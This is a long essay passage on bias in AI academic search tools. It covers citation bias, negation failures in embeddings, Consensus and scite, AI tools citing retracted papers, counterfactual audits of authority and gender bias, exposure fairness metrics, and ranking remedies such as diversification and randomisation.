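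Ke and colleagues concluded that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional", because their coefficient varies continuously, with no gap between ordinary and extreme papers. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) builds on the coefficient but still calls delayed recognition more or less rare. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that users of the coefficient must still choose a cutoff, which can be arbitrary. Much of this disagreement is about what "rare" means. A coefficient of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, but 1% of 22 million papers is more than 200,000.

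The study has two limits that matter for rankings. It left out nearly 13 million papers with no citations, so it misses any good work that was never cited. It also relies on citations, which don't always reflect a paper's influence. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 article on what became principal component analysis also began to rise sharply in 2002, but statisticians had already used the method for decades without citing him.

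### How AI search can miss contrary evidence

These studies measured human habits. A tool that ranks by citations, or learns from what people cite, will probably inherit the same biases, but that is an inference. A few studies have tested AI tools directly, and they suggest further problems.

An embedding model may represent "the drug lowers blood pressure" and "the drug does not lower blood pressure" almost identically, because the sentences share a topic and nearly all their words. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) tested searches for abstracts that contradict a given medical claim. They took the reciprocal of the first correct result's position in each search, then averaged these to score each method. Elaborate embedding methods scored 0.023, roughly what a method would score if the first contradiction always came 43rd. A system built on keyword matching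 scored 0.750.

The keyword system retrieves 1,000 papers, keeps sentences that contain one of 23 phrases such as "no evidence of", and uses a language model to decide which contradict the claim. It could still miss an objection phrased without a negative, such as "the benefit disappeared after adjustment for age". The scores also come from a small practice dataset. In an official 2025 evaluation on PubMed, the system ranked second among all teams at finding contradictions, but that ranking does not measure how many it missed.

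An embedding that ignores the word "not" ranks contrary papers the same way as supporting ones, and the contrary papers get lost because there are fewer of them. If one relevant paper in 20 disagrees with the rest, a summary of ten papers chosen at random will include no dissent about 60% of the time, and a summary of 50 about 8% of the time. The search engine Consensus summarises at most 10, 20 or 50 papers, depending on the mode, and chooses them partly by citations and journal reputation, which could make dissent even rarer.

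Keyword searches can also miss negative results, because authors are less likely to mention them in a title or abstract, and many tools have only the abstract when the full paper is behind a paywall. Language models may then oversimplify what remains. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study in which models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of cases, and broadened them nearly five times as often as human summaries did. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models often replace a critical citation with a supportive one.

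Chauhan argues that such effects multiply when AI systems search, write and evaluate research in sequence. He or she supposes that the three steps exaggerate positive evidence by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined factor of about 2.18. Chauhan chose these numbers with related research in mind and did not measure them in a working system. Chauhan also requires every factor to be at least 1, so the model cannot represent a step that reduces the bias, such as a deliberate search for contradictions. The argument is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show how large the problem is.

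Older work may be especially likely to be overlooked. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared AI tools with a hand-built list of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings storms to north-west Europe. The tools found recent articles more often than older ones, and some publishers' articles far more readily than others'. They found most or all of the most important articles. That is reassuring for well-known work, but an article whose importance has not yet been recognised would not be counted among them.

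### The Consensus Meter

For yes-or-no questions, Consensus displays a meter that sorts the papers it found into "yes", "no", "mixed" and "possibly". In his review *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) calls this a form of vote counting. Specialists in evidence synthesis largely abandoned vote counting decades ago, because it gives a study of 50 people the same weight as a study of 5,000 and ignores the size of the effect.

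The main example in Tay (2025), *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*, is whether chess training improves children's academic performance. The meter showed seven papers for "yes", two for "possibly", four for "mixed" and four for "no". None of the seven "yes" papers was a randomised trial, systematic review or meta-analysis, while studies with stronger designs tended to report negative results. Tay concluded that the evidence as a whole points to no causal effect. Consensus displays the details that led Tay to this conclusion, but a reader who looks only at the bars would conclude "probably yes".

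Counting more papers can make a tally less accurate. If a treatment works, but the studies are so small that each has only a 40% chance of detecting the benefit, a majority of five studies will detect it about 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 15% of the time. A meta-analysis would become more reliable as studies accumulated, because it pools their data. Publication bias can instead make a tally overstate the benefit, as the antidepressant trials show, so a reader cannot assume that the meter errs in a known direction.

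Tay considers the meter a conversation starter that is useful for teaching if someone explains its limits. Tay also says that Consensus does not recommend using it in place of a meta-analysis.

### What scite counts as disagreement

scite is a citation index that tries to separate agreement from disagreement. A model reads the text around each citation and labels it as supporting, contrasting or mentioning the cited work. By the company's own figures, 92.6% of citations are mentions, 6.5% are supporting and 0.8% are contrasting.

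*Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index* (Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown, 2023) checked scite's labels on citations in systematic reviews to retracted pharmacy papers. scite had classified 98 of these citations.

| Label | scite | Human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 42 |
| Mentioning | 96 | 39 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 |

Rife, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Bakker et al*, object that the test defined supporting and contrasting citations differently from scite. All four work for the company that owns scite and hold shares in it. The human coders counted a citation as supporting if a review included the retracted paper without criticism, and as contrasting if it mentioned the retraction or raised concerns. scite's categories depend on whether the citing authors present evidence for or against the earlier claim. By that rule, a sentence calling the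 1998 paper that linked vaccines to autism "now-discredited" is only a mention.

The objection is fair in that the test does not show how often scite breaks its own rules. But the test's results still matter to users, who might take zero contrasting citations to mean that nobody has found fault with a paper. Whether a warning without new evidence counts as disagreement is a value judgement, and scite's choice hides some warnings among the mentions. Definitions also cannot explain why scite had labels for fewer than a third of the 324 citations that Bakker and colleagues started with.

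### Retracted papers in AI tools

Retracted papers should be an easy case because journals formally withdraw them and public databases list tens of thousands of retractions, so a tool could look up a paper's status without judging the science. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether and why a journal had retracted it.

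| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Paper in overview without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones built for research. The marking was strict, since a tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" but did not say "retracted" was marked wrong. But it was lenient in one respect, because a tool could avoid an error in the overview by failing to find the paper. Ten of the 15 papers were the world's most cited retracted papers, and tools might do worse on obscure ones.

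Access to current information probably explains some of the differences. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that three open-weight models, run without web search, could rarely identify retracted papers, even high-profile ones. They also rarely said that a paper had been retracted when it hadn't. In an earlier test by Mike Thelwall and colleagues, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, ChatGPT wrote 6,510 reports on 217 retracted or publicly questioned papers and never mentioned the retractions or concerns.

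In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to beSpacific, Elicit referenced five of them, Perplexity 11 and Ai2's ScholarQA 17. Referencing a retracted paper is not always a failure, because a tool may also flag the retraction. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay tried eight tools on a retracted study of mentorship, and some, including Ai2's, flagged the retraction. Developers have updated most of these tools since 2025, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

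### When dissent is wrong or manufactured

A ranking that promoted every neglected paper would mostly promote papers that readers neglect for good reasons. Some dissent is dishonest. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a small group of scientists helped spread doubt about the dangers of smoking, acid rain and climate change.

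Research on bisphenol A shows why correcting for citation bias is complicated. In 2009, the philosopher Torsten Wilholt described how some industry-funded studies found no harm after using a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates. If the operator of a ranking system boosted negative results to make up for the citations they lose, it would boost these studies too.

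Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a way to identify harmful dissent in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (2015). They build on the argument, familiar from Rudner, that the evidence a claim needs depends on the cost of a mistake. In their view, dissent damages science if four conditions all hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences.
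- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- It protects producers from risk at the public's expense.
- The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

The rat studies plausibly meet all four conditions. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that no such test reliably identifies illegitimate dissent. Scientists often disagree about what the standards are and which risks are acceptable, so people could use the same conditions against honest critics. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also reject tests based on bad faith, because motives are hard to establish and a biased person can still raise a sound objection. They would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy than try to single out illegitimate dissenters.

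De Melo-Martín and Intemann seem right that nobody can sort all dissent into honest and harmful. But a search engine must rank every paper, so its operator cannot avoid judging. Some flaws can be found without knowing anyone's motives. For example, a toxicologist can give a known oestrogen to the same strain of rat used in a bisphenol A study. If the rats don't react, a negative result with bisphenol A means little. This approach fails when the dispute is about interpretation or acceptable risk. It would also be hard to automate from abstracts, which may not name the strain.

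### Why equal space is a value judgement

Giving each side equal space to avoid taking sides can mislead readers about how much support each side has. If 97 papers support a claim and three oppose it, a page divided equally between the two sides gives each opposing paper about 32 times as much space as each supporting one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in *Balance as bias* (2004) that just over half of the articles they sampled from leading US newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming. Readers could easily have concluded that climate scientists were evenly split.

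Giving each side space in proportion to its number of papers isn't neutral either, because it favours whichever side publishes more, including a company that can pay for many studies, and repeats the bias against negative results. Allocating space by the strength of the evidence seems better, but someone must then decide how to weigh a large observational study against a small trial.

The 2025 PubMed evaluation that Sahoo and colleagues entered allowed up to three supporting and three contradicting papers for each sentence, however many of each existed, and gave priority to the contradictions. That suits a researcher checking a claim for weaknesses, but a patient deciding whether to take a drug would probably benefit more from knowing that nearly all the good trials agree.

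## How to audit a ranking for the values in it

How an auditor can find out how much a ranking favours famous journals, recent work or the majority view depends on their access. Someone with the code can read it. Someone who can choose which papers a model compares can change one detail and see whether the result changes. Anyone with an account can count whose papers come first and repeat the search later.

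### Reading the code and the documentation

Code and training records can reveal choices that are not visible in the results. For example, nobody could have learned from Semantic Scholar's results page how its team had filtered the training data.

When a ranker consists of many decision trees, its code lists the signals but doesn't make clear how much each one matters for real queries. The published version may also differ from the one in use. If a language model does the ranking, an auditor can read the prompt but can't simply read a preference for certain venues from the model's billions of parameters.

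Outsiders usually have only a tool's documentation, which they can sometimes check against its behaviour. *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, a blog post by aarontay, does this for assistants attached to three library databases. Web of Science's assistant uses a language model to turn a question into a *Boolean query* (search terms joined by AND and OR), which it displays. Running that query in the ordinary database gave the same top eight papers in the same order, so a user can see how the assistant found them.

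The assistant for Primo, a library search system, shows its query but then reorders the top 30 results using embeddings, so a user can tell why a paper appeared but not why it came third. Scopus AI runs a second search by embeddings alongside its Boolean search, so sometimes a user can't tell why a paper appeared at all.

Other tools disclose less. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold, 2026) examined ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Perplexity, You.com and Consensus, and found that none showed which databases it had searched. The reports users could export also left out the date, the search terms and the model, so nobody could reconstruct the search.

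### Changing the authority signals

An auditor can run a counterfactual audit without the code, but must control what the model reads. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models this way in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. They wrote 250 questions on 25 computer science topics. For each question, a model received ten real papers and recommended one. It could read each paper's title and abstract, its venue and citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices.

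The models also answered two altered versions of each question. The swapped version exchanged the authority signals of prestigious and obscure papers. For example, it switched the details of a leading conference paper with 767 citations and a paper from a little-known venue with 60. The boosted version gave a mid-ranking paper an elite venue and affiliations, h-indices of 50 to 80, and three to five times its real citations. The titles, abstracts and order of the papers stayed the same. The team repeated all this with three different instructions and collected 17,898 usable answers.

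Swapping the signals changed 39.2% of recommendations, and boosting changed 21.7%. Chance probably caused some of these changes, because each prompt ran only once, at settings that let a model give different answers to the same prompt. An auditor needs to know how often recommendations change when nothing else does, just as Alemohammad and colleagues needed a random-choice baseline. Chance should affect both versions about equally, so it is unlikely to have changed more than 21.7% of recommendations. The swap itself therefore probably changed at least 17.5%.

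The direction of the changes is harder to interpret. Jinadu and colleagues gave each paper an authority score that combined its signals. After boosting, 68.2% of the changed recommendations went towards a paper with a higher score, but after a swap only 40.9% did. They suggest that a swap reshuffles prestige across the whole list, so the changes go in different directions.

With their true details, the most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates but got 52.1% of the recommendations. After the swap, they got 32.5%, while the least prestigious papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%, almost equal to their 20% share of the candidates. The prestigious details given to the obscure papers may have roughly offset any preference the models had for the other papers' abstracts, but choosing at random would produce similar shares.

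The result for boosted papers held when the team weighted all the signals equally, but not when it scored authority by citations alone (51.4%, no different from chance). The models also chose boosted papers only slightly more often than expected by chance (27.1% compared with 25.6%). These figures are hard to reconcile with boosting one paper in ten, which chance would pick 10% of the time. There is good evidence that authority signals affect the models' choices, but weaker evidence about how much prestige raises a paper's chance of being chosen.

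### Which signals and which models

The main experiment changed several signals together, so it can't separate their effects. A pilot with 15,000 runs separated them by giving a model ten entries with the same title and abstract but different authority signals. The team turned the results into weights that add up to 1. Venue had the largest weight (0.35), followed by the authors' median h-index (0.29), their highest h-index (0.19), citations (0.14) and affiliation (0.03).

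The pilot used only three small open models and five topics, so the order may not hold for larger models. The signals also explained only a small part of the variation in choices. Affiliation may matter more when a reader doesn't have h-indices.

In the main experiment, the commercial models changed their recommendations least. The first two columns combine all three instructions, and the last two show the results of a swap under a neutral instruction and a mild warning against prestige.

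| Model | Changed by swap | Changed by boost | Swap, neutral | Swap, mild warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 33.2% | 14.0% | 44.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 41.9% | 35.4% | 49.0% | 42.5% |
| Mistral (7B) | 49.7% | 22.0% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
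| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 51.6% | 28.8% | 60.0% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63.2% | 35.2% | 73.6% | 65.2% |

The team classed the first three as frontier models, though their developers have since released stronger ones. It also ran them without extended reasoning, which might have changed how sensitive they were to prestige.

### Why explanations are a poor guide

The reasons a model gives for its choices can mislead an auditor. Jinadu and colleagues asked models to justify each choice and counted the justifications that mentioned authority. A strong instruction to ignore all signs of prestige cut the share of such justifications from 31.6% to 7.6%, but it cut the share of choices that a swap changed only from 44.2% to 31.4%. An auditor who read only the justifications would have overestimated how well the instruction worked.

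The size of the gap is uncertain. An instruction can stop a model from writing "highly cited", but it can't remove changes due to chance. The team also counted mentions by searching for set phrases, some of which, such as "recent" and "impactful", needn't refer to prestige. Even so, a model's stated reasons seem to be weak evidence about what affected its choice, so an auditor should test the choice directly.

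The mild instruction was to disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. It raised the share of choices changed by a swap in all three frontier models, by 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points. None of these increases was statistically significant alone, but together they were (p = 0.02). Unlike the strong instruction, the mild one didn't mention venues, so models may have relied more on venue once they were told to ignore the other signals. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

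### Changing the names of authors

The same method can test for gender bias. *Who Gets Cited?* gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic the titles and abstracts of 660 papers from 22 fields. Each paper came with a list of 20, 30 or 48 works that it cited, and in the main tests the model picked the ten most relevant. Jiangen He replaced the author names on every listed work with invented ones, either all men's or all women's, and each work appeared in both versions.

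When one gender was in the minority on a list, GPT-4o chose the minority's works about 9% more often if the names were men's than if they were women's. Claude Sonnet instead favoured whichever gender was more common on the list, by about 4%. In lists with equal numbers of each, no model had a significant preference. A simple preference for men doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's results, so the effect may depend on the make-up of the list in a way that nobody has explained. Adding an instruction to treat all authors neutrally barely helped.

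These audits isolate the cause of a change very well, but they test a model, not a whole product. An outsider can't edit a paper's venue in Google Scholar's index. The researchers also supplied all the candidates, so their audits miss any preference introduced when a tool retrieves papers.

### Measuring exposure across groups

To study a live product, an auditor can record its results and add up each group's exposure. A common formula gives the paper at rank r an exposure of 1/log₂(1 + r). First place is worth 1 unit, second 0.63, fifth 0.39 and tenth 0.29. A group's exposure is the sum for its papers:

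exposure = Σ 1/log₂(1 + rank)

In a list of ten, the top five papers get 2.95 of the 4.54 units of exposure, or 65%. If five papers came from rich countries and five from poor ones, and the papers from rich countries took the top five places, the papers from poor countries would have half of the places but only 35% of the exposure.

Measuring exposure can reveal gaps that a headcount would miss. *Systematic comparison of gender inequality in scientific rankings across disciplines* (Jaramillo, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) ranked researchers in 18 fields by citations, using 67.7 million papers from Semantic Scholar. Women were under-represented at the top in every field. The gap was largest in mathematics, where the 1,000 most cited women ranked 24 times further down than the 1,000 most cited men. Only 16% of the mathematicians were women, so the ratio would be about five (84 divided by 16)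 even if men and women had the same pattern of citations. The rest of the gap needs another explanation, such as shorter careers or unfair citing, which the ranking alone can't identify.

### The TREC Fair Ranking track

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where teams test search systems on shared tasks. In 2019 and 2020, TREC's Fair Ranking track used real queries from Semantic Scholar. Teams had to rank papers in a way that was useful to searchers and fair to groups of authors, and they learned which groups only after submitting.

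*Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) treats a ranking as fair if each group's share of exposure matches its share of relevance. It measures unfairness by squaring the difference between the two shares for each group, adding the squares and taking the square root. Suppose authors from developing economies account for 20% of the relevance but get 10% of the exposure, while other authors account for 80% and get 90%. The unfairness is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

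The organisers scored every system twice, once with authors grouped by their country's level of development and once by h-index, and the order of the systems changed. A system can look fair or unfair depending on which groups the auditor compares, so choosing the groups is a value judgement. Shuffling the papers at random did well on fairness but was the worst method for searchers.

TREC also assumed that attention falls much faster than in the logarithmic formula. In its model, readers went on to the next paper only half the time after an irrelevant one, and even less often after a relevant one. The top five of ten papers therefore hold at least 97% of the exposure, compared with 65% under the logarithmic formula. An auditor who borrows a formula without checking how people read could greatly overstate or understate a gap.

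The measure of relevance was a more serious problem, because the organisers counted a paper as relevant if someone had clicked on it, and clicks can reflect the same fame the organisers wanted to counteract. A ranking could therefore match exposure to this measure perfectly and still give unknown authors too little exposure.

For the 2020 TREC Fair Ranking Track, the organisers weighted clicks by position and had each system rank the same query 100 times. A system could then be fair by rotating equally relevant papers at the top. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best of the 28 entries all did this. In 2021 the track switched to Wikimedia articles, according to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021).

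### Results by gender, race and country

Some audits compare a tool's results with a reference list. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4, a Chinese model, to name 50 important scholars in each of four areas of computer science. They found no significant difference in gender, race or country between the models' lists and reference lists they had compiled from citation counts and their own screening.

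This is weak evidence of fairness. The reference lists were mostly men, so a model could match them by reproducing an existing imbalance. With only 50 names per list, the test could also miss a moderate difference. The team inferred race from names, using methods that sometimes gave conflicting results.

Other audits compare tools with each other. *‘GenAI’ Literature Search Tools and Scholarly Diversity* (Chandler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) compares the top 20 articles from five AI tools and five traditional databases on each of four topics in higher education, 800 results in all. The AI tools' results were much more geographically diverse than the databases' but not consistently more gender-balanced. Both kinds of tool favoured highly cited articles and journals with high impact factors.

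Comparisons like these show what users get, but not why. The AI tools might have ranked papers differently, or searched collections with more papers from outside the usual countries. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* warns that a gap in a tool's results may only mean that a publisher blocked the tool. It recommends checking the tool's search record, if there is one, to see where this happened.

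### Repeating the same search

Running a search twice requires the least access, and it can show whether the other measurements are reliable. Dathe and colleagues asked each tool the same psychology question twice, in separate conversations. They divided the number of sources in both lists by the number of different sources across the two lists. The overlap was 11.8% for Perplexity, 17.6% for You.com, 25.0% for ChatGPT and 28.0% for Consensus. DeepSeek gave no sources. For two lists of 50 papers, 28% would mean that about 22 papers appeared in both. One question is too few to rank the tools, but the overlap was low for all four.

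Leon and Kudelka (2026) published a fuller protocol in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*. They compared four tools across sixteen runs, recorded up to 20 results from each, and checked whether every paper's DOI, its permanent identifier, led to the right record. They also compared the results with a list they had built from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Questions in ordinary language often returned too few papers, with faulty references and little overlap with that list. Boolean queries produced more records that could be checked, but the results still changed from run to run, so a list whose references are all correct may still differ from the list another run would produce.

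Part of the instability comes from the query. In aarontay's informal tests, the same question produced a different Boolean query about one time in five in Web of Science's and Primo's assistants, and about half the time in Scopus AI. Embedding search adds more variation, because many systems save time by searching only approximately for the closest papers.

Repeating a search over months can also reveal changes to the system, but only if the auditor knows how much results vary within a day. If two lists from the same afternoon share 60% of their papers, a list from the next month that shares 58% is no sign of a change. A much larger drop would be a sign of one, but the auditor couldn't tell from it whether the operator had added papers, replaced the model or altered the ranking.

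Instability isn't always a fault. The best TREC entries deliberately varied their order so that more authors would be seen, although a systematic reviewer needs a search that others can repeat.

### An order for the work

A university library that wanted to audit a search tool could combine these methods as follows:

1. Write down what the ranking is for and which preferences would count against it. An auditor who compares enough groups will find a gap somewhere, so this has to come before the results.
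2. Collect real queries from several fields. In the authority experiment, a swap changed 15.7% of recommendations on attention mechanisms, a component of language models, but 57.8% on text summarisation.
3. Read whatever the operator has published and list the signals to test.
4. Run every query at least twice without changing anything.
5. If the tool or its underlying model accepts a supplied list of papers, change one signal at a time. If 12% of first choices change between identical runs and 30% change when the venue does, venue probably accounts for about 18 points.
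6. Record the live results and measure exposure by group.
7. Repeat the audit on a fixed schedule and after every announced update.

An auditor can detect large effects with only a few hundred queries, but small ones take many more. Suppose a model picks works with men's names 36% of the time and works with women's names 33% of the time, a relative gap of 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, an auditor would need about 4,000 independent choices for each gender.

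### When a preference is a fault

An audit can show that a ranking favours certain papers, but calling that a fault requires a further argument. Jinadu and colleagues explicitly argue that the model's behaviour was biased because the user asked for the paper that best addressed a question and wasn't told that the model's choice depended on prestige. They accept that the same behaviour wouldn't be bias if the user had asked for highly cited work.

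Authority signals, such as acceptance at a selective conference, can contain real information about whether a paper is sound. Suppose an abstract leaves a reader 50% confident that a paper is sound, and a conference accepts 40% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones. Learning that the conference accepted the paper should raise the reader's confidence to 80%. Reviewers read the whole paper, so the venue can reveal something that the abstract doesn't. A model that ignored the venue would do worse at finding sound papers, although it might give new authors a better chance.

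To measure how much a venue indicates about a paper's quality, an auditor would need independent judgements of the full papers as well as a test that holds the abstract fixed. Those judgements would show whether the choices that changed with the venue had become better or worse. But greater accuracy doesn't always make a ranking better. If men's names predicted future citations, a model that used them would forecast citations more accurately, but most people would object, because a paper's merit doesn't depend on its author's gender and the forecast would help to preserve the imbalance the model had learned.

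## How to change what a ranking favours

An operator who finds an unwanted preference in a ranking can change it in several ways. Nearly all of them involve a trade-off, because showing readers more of some kinds of papers means showing them fewer of others.

### Less weight on citations

The simplest remedy is to lower the weight on popularity. Suppose a search engine gives each paper the score

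relevance + w × log₁₀(1 + citations),

where the operator chooses w. Paper A has a relevance of 0.80 and 1,000 citations, and paper B has a relevance of 0.75 and 10 citations.

| w | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.802 | A |
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.750 | A |
| −0.05 | 0.650 | 0.698 | B |

The two logarithms are about 3.00 and 1.04, so A's lead is 0.05 + 1.96w, which reaches zero when w is about −0.026. Removing the citation bonus therefore shrinks A's lead but leaves A first, and only a penalty on citations can put B ahead. If B were the more relevant paper, with 0.80 to A's 0.75, the order would flip at about +0.026 instead. A weight of 0.05 would then put A first, despite its lower relevance, because it has more citations.

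A general penalty is hard to justify, since it would push papers down because other scientists found them useful. The evidence supports only removing the bonus. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* used the same logarithm and found that adding citation counts generally lowered recall, but it tried only weights of zero or more, so it did not test a penalty. Better use of the text helped more. Recall in the first 25 results rose from 71.2% to 76.9% when the researchers searched with each citing sentence both alone and together with the two sentences before it, then blended in a keyword score.

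If a language model does the ranking, the operator should withhold the citation counts, because telling a model to ignore prestige works poorly. *RESEARCHHUB* (Manoranjan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for medical preprints whose retrieval model never reads citation counts or authors' names. It put the right paper in the top ten for 89.2% of test queries. A language model had written each query from that paper's abstract, so real searches are probably harder.

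Removing citations from a ranking might let weak work rise, but citations are a poor filter for weak work. They are almost no help in judging a new paper, and in psychology they do not predict whether a result will replicate. An operator could instead check for retractions or, in medicine, favour stronger study designs, though these checks take more effort and many fields have no agreed ranking of designs. Newcomers may still want to know what everyone else has read, so the tool can display citation counts without using them to set the order.

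### Adjusting citations for field and age

An operator who wants to keep using citations can make them fairer with a field-weighted measure, as Keenious does. A simple version divides each paper's count by the average for its field and year. A mathematics paper with 12 citations in a group that averages 4 scores 3. A neuroscience paper with 60 citations in a group that averages 30 scores 2, so it ranks below the mathematics paper despite having five times as many citations.

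The adjusted score is unreliable for new papers. If papers in a field average half a citation after three months, a single citation raises a paper's score from 0 to 2. Adding five to both the paper's citation count and the field average reduces that score to about 1.1, though the choice of five is arbitrary. The score also depends on where someone draws the boundaries between fields. A paper on statistical methods for genetics could score well among statistics papers and badly among genetics papers.

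Normalising citation counts by field and year removes only the differences between fields and years. A negative result tends to get fewer citations than a positive one from the same field and year, so it would still rank lower.

### Avoiding repetition

A list can be highly relevant and still contain ten papers that make the same point. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) proposed a remedy called *maximal marginal relevance* in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. It builds the list one paper at a time, choosing

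next paper = arg max [λ × Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(d, s)].

Here d is any candidate not yet in the list, q is the query, and s is any paper already in the list. The first term rewards similarity to the query, and the second penalises similarity to the closest paper already in the list. With λ = 1 the method ranks by relevance alone, and lower values give more variety.

Suppose papers X, Y and Z have relevance 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70. Y nearly repeats X, with a similarity of 0.95, while Z's similarity to X is only 0.30. X comes first because it is the most relevant. With λ = 0.7, Y then scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.33, and Z scores 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.40, so Z comes second. If λ were above about 0.78, Y would come second.

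Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting a search with λ at about 0.3 to survey a topic, then raising it to about 0.7 to focus. In their pilot study, four of five undergraduates chose the method over ordinary ranking for a search task, but five people are too few to establish much.

ResearchHub uses a related method that favours sets of relevant papers that differ from one another. Across 2,000 queries, its default setting raised the average number of subtopics in a list from 2.83 to 3.52 and lowered average similarity by 5.1%. The tool found the correct paper equally often at every setting, but each query had only one, so the test could not show whether other relevant papers dropped out of the lists.

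*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that documents on the same side can use different arguments and wording, so a diverse list can still be one-sided. Diversifying a list by content could even push a dissenting paper down, because an embedding that misses the word "not" would make the paper look like a repeat. An operator who wants both sides in the list has to classify papers by their conclusions and decide how much space each side deserves.

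### Giving unseen papers a chance

A ranking trained on clicks or citations gets no data about a paper that nobody sees. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) proposed moving a few unexplored web pages up the results at random. The operator keeps the first few results fixed, then fills each later place with a random page from the unexplored pool with probability r, and otherwise with the next page in the usual order. If only the first result is fixed and r is 0.1, the next nine places contain an average of 0.9 unexplored pages.

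The team tested a simpler version on a website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers over 45 days. One group saw pages ranked by popularity, while the other saw a ranking in which new pages started just below 20th place. The share of votes that rated a page funny was about 60% higher in the second group.

This is good evidence that a popularity ranking can hide things people would like. The result may not apply as well to papers, because anyone can judge a joke in seconds, whereas clicks on a paper are weak evidence of its soundness and citations take a year or more to arrive. Specialised topics may also have too few searches to give each new paper much exposure. If 1,000 unseen papers share an average of 0.9 first-page places per search, each appears there about once in 1,100 searches. Pandey and colleagues warn that too much randomness would cancel the benefit, since many new pages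 are poor and every promotion displaces a better-known page.

Dunivin and Smaldino (2025), in *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity*, propose that academic search engines give popularity less weight and add random noise to it, and perhaps to relevance and recency as well. They compare researchers who use Google Scholar to ants that follow the strongest scent trail and strengthen it as they go. They argue that some concentration of attention helps, because scientists need shared references, but that too much hides unusual ideas and worsens existing inequalities.

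A small amount of noise mainly changes the order of papers with similar totals. Suppose w is 0.05 in the example above, and the search engine adds an independent random number with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each total. B would then rank above A in about 15% of searches, but a paper with a total of 0.60 would rank above A in fewer than 1%. Dunivin and Smaldino did not test the proposals in their essay.

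Adding randomness to a ranking can also make it less fair, as Bower, Lum and colleagues found at Twitter (*Random Isn't Always Fair*, 2022). In their example, ten readers each receive a set of four candidates and read only the first. The original ranking gives each of ten items one reader, but one item is in all ten sets, usually in last place. If the system shuffles every set, that item gets 2.5 readers on average and six others drop to 0.75. An academic search that follows citations could have this problem, because famous papers would enter many sets. Bower and colleagues suggest lowering an item's chance of a high place the more sets it appears in. They tested this on simulated data and a credit dataset, not on papers.

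### Letting readers set the weights

Dunivin and Smaldino's main proposal is to let researchers adjust the weights on popularity, recency and relevance themselves, even for a single search. The same person might want the standard reference one day and neglected work the next.

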